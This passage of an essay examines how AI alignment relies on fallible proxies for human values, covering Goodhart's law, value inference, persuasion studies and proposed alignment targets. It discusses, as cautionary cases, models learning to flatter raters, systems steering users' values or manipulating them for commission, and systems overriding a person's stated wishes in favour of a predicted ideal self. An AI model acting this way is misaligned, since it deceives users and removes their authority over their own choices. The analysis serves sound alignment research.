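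The values of the character a model plays still make a difference, because whatever drives the character's choices also drives what the model does in the world. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The comparison is apt, but unlike a stage actor's performance, the model's includes real actions. When the model writes a program or sends an email as the assistant, the program runs and the email arrives.

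The comparison with an actor also fails once the play ends. An actor who has played Iago returns to his own values, but nobody has found a second set of values in a language model that takes over when the assistant's turn ends. Defenders of the role-play view can answer that this means there is nobody behind the character, only a system that could play a swindler just as well. Ajayi and colleagues cite a growing body of research that complicates this answer by linking personas to stable internal representations that affect many aspects of a model's behaviour.

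Checking which standards survive a change of role is a better test of a model's values than asking who is behind the character. A model can write convincing dialogue for a swindler in a novel and still refuse to help a user swindle a pensioner. While it writes, its emotion vectors track the swindler's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's reactions when the story ends. If the model kept refusing across many roles and settings, it would be hard to attribute the refusal only to the role it was playing. If a new role were enough to make it help with the fraud, the standard would belong to the assistant role rather than to the model.

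## What follows for AI alignment

Developers train an assistant to refuse to help with fraud because they and the people who rate its answers think fraud is wrong. If people had direct access to their values, a rater's choice between two answers would accurately show what the rater values, and developers would only have to collect enough choices. If people, like AI systems, reach their values through fallible representations, the choice is only evidence of what the rater values, and someone has to interpret it.

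Suppose a rater prefers an answer that praises a user's business plan to one that points out the plan will lose money. She may value encouragement, or she may have liked the tone and not checked the figures. If tired raters nearly always prefer praise, a tired rater's choice is weak evidence of her values, as the diner's disgust at ant larvae was weak evidence of theirs. A developer who treats the choice as a measurement of her values will train the model to flatter people.

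Many researchers don't address this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them didn't define values, and they relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Why behaviour can't settle what someone values

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and keeps pressing 0. An outsider has a third button, X. When the outsider presses it, the agent switches to pressing 1, and when the outsider presses it again, the agent switches back to 0.

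The agent's complete behavior fits at least three accounts of what it values. The agent may value pressing 0, in which case X works like forced brain surgery. It may value pressing 1, in which case X frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure, so that it does what it values both before and after X is pressed. Someone who wanted to help the agent should leave X alone if the first account is right and press it if the second is, while pressing X makes no difference if the third is right.

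One reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, yet nobody thinks a pen has values. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like this agent, because no one is sure whether the considerations that sway people have to do with values. A man who becomes more generous after two glasses of wine may be losing his judgement or his inhibitions, and we can't tell which from how much he gives.

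Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. The person's complete behaviour, meaning what they would do in every situation, is π = p(R). An observer who knows π perfectly still has to work out both p and R, and the paper proves that for any reward function, some planner produces π.

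A man who eats a slice of cake every afternoon may value cake and pursue it rationally, or he may value his health but have a weak will. He may value nothing and follow a fixed routine. He may even hate cake and always do what is worst by his own standards. More observation can't rule out any of these explanations if they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't help here. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

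(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Reversing both signs adds very little to the description, so the theory that the man hates cake and always acts against his values is about as simple as the theory it reverses. The sensible theory, that he values his health and has a weak will, is probably more complex than some of the absurd ones, because it has to include how weak his will is and when he gives in. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

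People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption might be that people who regret a choice immediately and repeatedly were probably acting against their values. An AI system could use these assumptions too, but it couldn't derive them from behaviour alone.

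Looking inside the brain would provide more evidence but would still require assumptions. Another reader pointed out that a chess program scores positions and picks the move with the best score, so the score seems to be what it wants. Armstrong answered that a program that guards its bishops might care about bishops, or might want to win and overvalue bishops because of bad programming. People face the same difficulty when they interpret themselves. The lawyer who felt flat on her first morning as a partner had to assume that flatness counts against a job before she could learn anything from the feeling.

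### Caring about things that may not exist

Perfect self-knowledge wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people's values mostly concern things outside their own minds. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country the news ignores. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If some pictures do show mass graves, probably because they come from news reports, the person ranks those worlds low, and the system may learn to keep genocides out of the news.

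People describe what they value using their own picture of the world, which can be wrong. This complicates the obvious remedy of having the system pursue what the person really values rather than the person's estimate of how things are going. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI system could do to satisfy the wish.

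Suppose a woman leaves out rice every evening so that her dead father won't go hungry. A system that adopted her beliefs about the world would share her mistake, if it is one. A system with more accurate beliefs would conclude that there is no hungry father to feed. It could decide that she really values honouring his memory, but she might say that this misses the point. Facts about the dead don't settle which part of her value to keep once her belief is corrected, so someone has to decide.

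Many cases are easier. Wentworth points out that even an alien with very different concepts could recognise trees as a recurring pattern, because looking at one tree provides information about others. A person who values old oaks and an AI system that classifies plants by DNA could therefore agree on which trees to protect.

Behaviour also leaves out much of what people value. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, without ever being able to help or find out. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict the rest of their values from a small sample.

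### The best-rated of a thousand options

A simple calculation shows how Goodhart's law applies when a system picks the option with the highest rating. Suppose that

rating = true value + error,

where the true value and the error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

How high the best of n options will rate depends on n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the average maximum of n draws from a bell curve with variance 1:

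average maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

For 1,000 options this is about 3.24, and multiplying by 1.41 gives an average top rating of about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a rating. The true value of the top-rated option therefore averages about 2.3, compared with about 3.24 if the system could choose by true value.

The same arithmetic applies to a person who chooses by feel. A woman views ten flats and takes the one that feels best. Her feeling about each flat reflects how much she will value living there, plus an error that depends on things like the weather that day. With the same variances, her favourite will feel like 2.2 on average and turn out to be worth about 1.1. She will tend to be disappointed even if she is honest with herself and her feelings are unbiased.

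Following her feelings was still better than choosing a flat at random, which would have been worth 0 on average. With errors of this kind, searching more options keeps improving the true value of the top-rated one, but also widens the gap between its rating and its true value. Among a million options, the top-rated one has an average rating of about 6.9 and an average true value of about 3.4.

Some errors are worse. Suppose that five of 1,000 answers contain flattery that adds ten points to their rating and nothing to their value. One of these five will almost certainly get the highest rating, but its true value will average only about 0.8. Training a model on ratings reinforces whatever raises them, so the model will learn to flatter if flattery works. A drug that acts on the brain's reward signals can similarly mislead a person who chooses by feel.

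The calculation also assumes, often wrongly, that errors are unrelated to true value. For example, raters may make larger mistakes about answers to difficult questions, where good answers matter most. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse the problem without this assumption in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*. As their title suggests, the harm from optimising a proxy varies from case to case.

### "People manage with proxies, so AI systems can too"

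People manage with proxies up to a point, but partly because of conditions that AI systems may not share. So even if everyone relies on proxies, it may not be safe for AI systems to do so.

The woman looking for a flat had ten options. If she could have searched through a million, she would have been more likely to come across one that fooled her. People also get tired and full, so someone who overvalues cake usually stops after the second slice. A system that maximises a score has no such limit unless somebody builds one in.

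People's bodies are also similar, so one person's feelings are a fairly good proxy for another's. A cook who has never met her guests can guess that they won't enjoy rotten meat, because it disgusts her. A language model can learn from text what disgusts people, but it has no bodily reactions of its own to help it judge an unfamiliar case.

People correct one another, too. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, observes that parents have always produced children, intelligent beings whose values might differ from theirs and whom they can't fully control. Parents still usually pass on subtle norms, which LaCroix thinks requires language. If a boy thinks honesty means telling his aunt she looks old, someone will soon correct him. Chatbots can now take part in such conversations, but a user's objection doesn't usually change the model itself.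 Ahmed and colleagues warn that developers who replace human raters with AI judges may also remove ways for people to contest the values trained into models.

The biggest difference between humans and AI systems may be that a model can be copied. If 1,000 people judge a case independently, and each person's error has a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average judgement has a standard deviation of about 0.03. But 1,000 copies of one model may all make the same error, and averaging their judgements wouldn't reduce it. A model's prejudice could therefore affect every court that uses it, while a magistrate's affects one courtroom.

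AI systems may still be able to rely on proxies safely. Developers can limit how hard a system optimises, use several different models and give people ways to object. But they have to provide these protections deliberately, and human experience with proxies is no evidence that a system without them will be safe.

### "There are no values to align to"

Armstrong opens his essay by remarking that humans have no values, but immediately adds that this is true only without strong assumptions about their rationality. The theorem shows that observations can't determine a person's values, which doesn't imply that those values don't exist or that alignment has no target. Similarly, a patient can have a particular infection even if her doctor can't identify it from her temperature alone.

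It is also hard to believe that every way of assigning values to people is equally good. Almost nobody wants to go blind or to see their children hurt. Someone who took seriously the theory that people hate being well and consistently act against that preference couldn't decide whether to treat a headache.

Values do seem to be indeterminate in places. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. A patient who accepts the treatment under one description and refuses it under the other may have no settled view about that level of risk. But she still wants to live and to avoid pain, and her doctor can base much of their advice on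 those values. Where she has no settled view, an AI system that chose the description would in effect be making the decision for her.

### "AI could know our values better than we do"

If people can be wrong about their own values, somebody else might sometimes be right about them. A husband may learn from his wife that he is angry about the dishes, and a chatbot that has read a user's messages for a year may detect things about the user that the user hasn't noticed.

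In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to behave like a good friend. The instructions didn't mention values. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 questions about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. An AI system then answered the same questionnaire on their behalf, using only the chats.

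On the six-point scale, the system's answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time. Random answers would be within one point a third to half of the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing where each came from, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the AI system's. Still, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, while only seven thought that AI can have them.

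When a participant hadn't mentioned something, the system often took this as evidence that it mattered little to them. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the system gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Another had rated his interest in wealth 5, but the system gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. He found this reasoning forced. Other disagreements seemed to be the participants' own fault, and some participants realised they had misread a question.

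These comparisons can't show that the system's ratings were more accurate than people's own, because the questionnaire is also only evidence of what they value. One woman rated her care for nature at 5, and the system rated it at 2. She thought the lower rating was fair, since she cared about nature but did little to protect it. Her own rating may have been too high, or the system's may have reflected what she has time for rather than what she values. A better test would compare how well a person and the system predict which decisions that person will be glad of a year later.

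An AI system might well do better on such a test one day, especially about patterns people would rather not notice. But, as Moran argued, people settle some of what they want by deciding. If a man forgave his brother only because a system had predicted he would, the system would have influenced the decision it predicted.

### AI systems that change people's minds

Some of Yun's participants changed their view of themselves after reading the system's reasons. The man who had rated national security at 5 read that he never thought about it and said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. The explanation was fluent, but it was based on his not having mentioned national security to a chatbot, and it led him to doubt a value he may well hold.

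Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a design that uses a system's apparent understanding of people to steer them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), a follow-up by members of the team, concludes that the system reshaped how participants saw themselves. However, the study was small and didn't check whether the changes lasted. It also had no comparison group that received explanations from a person or received no explanations.

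Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that AI systems can change attitudes. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

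The second result is good news if the theories were false, and it shows that influence isn't always manipulation. Both experiments measured opinions rather than lasting standards, so they don't show that AI systems can change what people value most. But opinions about society often depend on values, and people may talk to an assistant every day for years.

### Who sets the standard

People and AI systems may both represent human values imperfectly, but people could still set the standard that AI systems have to match. In Anscombe's example, a shopper's list determines what should go in the basket, while a detective's list only records what the shopper puts in. Suppose a woman gives an AI system her shopping list. If the system misreads "lentils" as "lemons", it makes a mistake. If she crosses out the lentils, a basket without them becomes the right one.

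In alignment, human values are the standard against which an AI system is judged. If a woman decides after long thought that she cares more about her friends than her career, her decision may change what the system ought to help her with. If the system comes to represent her as caring more about her friends when she doesn't, it is mistaken about her.

This difference doesn't require people to know themselves especially well. A patient decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows more about her body and may be better at predicting whether she will be glad she had it. She has this authority because it is her body and her life, but her decision doesn't settle what treatment other patients should get.

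Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose the shopping system earns a commission on lemons and persuades the woman that lentils are bad for her. She crosses them off the list herself, and the basket then matches it. If every revision counted as legitimate, a system could become perfectly aligned by getting people to want whatever it was already going to do.

We therefore need a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. That sounds right, but we can't apply it without already knowing the reward function, and their theorem shows that we can't infer it from behaviour alone. In the button example, pressing X counts as overriding the agent only if the agent valued pressing 0 all along.

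Another test is whether the person would keep the revision after learning how it came about. The shopper would probably put lentils back on the list once she heard about the commission. A man whose friend tricked him into going to the opera may learn about the trick years later and love opera as much as ever, and that love seems to be his own. But the test fails if the manipulation is thorough enough. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed into devotion to her work, might be grateful when she finds out. So it also matters whether people could weigh the reasons at the time and say no.

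Honest mistakes call for a different response. A father who has always told his children the truth may stop after reading that honesty about illness harms them, unaware that the research was fabricated. A helpful system should tell him that the research is fabricated. If it silently acted on his old view instead, it would take the decision away from him, even if it correctly predicted that he would return to that view.

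Some revisions may be wrong even without trickery or factual error. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) notes that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted by 77 to 45 in the 1830s to deny Black men the vote. It is hard to accept that the decision made it right for any human or machine to exclude them. The delegates were deciding for people who had no say, so they had no authority to set the standard alone. Anyone who thinks moral truth doesn't depend on attitudes will add that the decision would have been wrong even if everyone had agreed.

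So human revisions can also miss a target. People's authority is better understood as a right to decide certain matters than as a guarantee that they will decide well. The usual definition of alignment also assumes, without argument, that only human values count. If an AI system turned out to have values of its own that mattered morally, the definition wouldn't justify ignoring them.

### What developers could aim at instead

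Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a better target than people's current preferences. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to move her mother, who has early dementia, into a care home.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would agree. Such a system would try to work out what the daughter would choose if she fully understood dementia and had thought through her guilt and exhaustion.

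This approach handles factual mistakes well and doesn't require people to know their values already. But the order in which people consider things can affect what they end up endorsing, even if they are fully informed. Nobody can carry out the reflection to check the prediction, so the system's model of the idealised daughter would be another proxy. If the system acted on that model against the actual daughter's stated wishes, she would lose the authority that made her values the standard.

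Kim and colleagues object to mimetic alignment, their term for deriving what AI systems ought to do purely from what people do or say. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and warn that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. An anchored system would instead rely on principles such as honesty and respect for autonomy. It could aim to be honest in general, not just as honest as the average person. They favour a hybrid that takes its standards from principles and its facts from observation. In the daughter's case, respect for autonomy would require the system to ask what the mother wants, even if most families don't.

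One of their principles forbids acting on reasons that would no longer hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. A shoplifter's reasons are that he wants a watch and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he couldn't get away with it. But the rule also seems to condemn a woman who swims at six in the morning because the pool is empty then. Its defenders could describe her reasons differently, but they would have to judge which description is right. Anchoring protects a system from copying people's bad behaviour, but people still have to choose and interpret the anchors, and they can make mistakes.

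In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a 2025 workshop draft, the philosopher Ruth Chang also rejects current preferences as the target. Chang compares AI designers to King Midas, who wanted happiness and asked for gold. One example is a health-care algorithm that used future spending as a measure of need. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have selected, because they tended to receive less care than equally sick white patients. Chang proposes building systems that process information about values themselves, instead of using measures like cost as proxies. Chang also argues that the system should hand genuinely hard choices back to a person, whose response can then shape their own values.

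For the daughter, this would mean comparing how far each option respects her mother's dignity, as well as distance and price. If neither option were better overall, the system would leave the choice to her. This fits well with the idea that people partly make their values by committing themselves. It is less clear that it avoids proxies, because if the information about dignity comes from people's judgements, it is as fallible as they are. In the health-care example, spending was a bad proxy for need. A direct measure of illness might have worked much better, but it would still be a proxy.

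Kanwal and Tran focus on how talking to the system affects the daughter. They describe layers of preferences, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values, and argue that people form all of them partly through interaction. On this view, alignment includes governing how AI systems influence that process. They want people's values to remain coherent and informed as they develop, and people to endorse the changes themselves. A system designed this way might detect that its questions about cost were making the daughter forget her promise to her mother, and ask about the promise.

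This is the only one of these proposals that treats influence as the central problem, and the experiments on attitudes suggest the problem is real. But a system that monitors and steers how people's values develop would have a lot of power over them. Someone would have to decide which changes count as healthy, and a company might count attachment to its product as healthy.

Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophy is partly the skill of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases that no existing rule or example covers, and that AI systems will have to do this constantly. Suppose the mother agreed to a care home five years ago, refuses now, and won't remember the conversation tomorrow. To respect her consent, the system has to work out what consent means for someone in her position.

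Carlsmith thinks AI systems need to be both able and disposed to reason about these questions in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Sufficiently advanced systems will probably acquire the ability, so he is more worried about the disposition. A model can describe an attack as harmful when asked and still carry it out, and it might likewise write an excellent essay on consent and then ignore the mother's wishes. Carlsmith doesn't think an AI system's values have to be exactly right, as they would if it were going to rule the universe. But good philosophical reasoning may depend on starting points specific to people. If so, an AI system could reason as carefully as any human philosopher and still reach conclusions about the mother that no human would accept.
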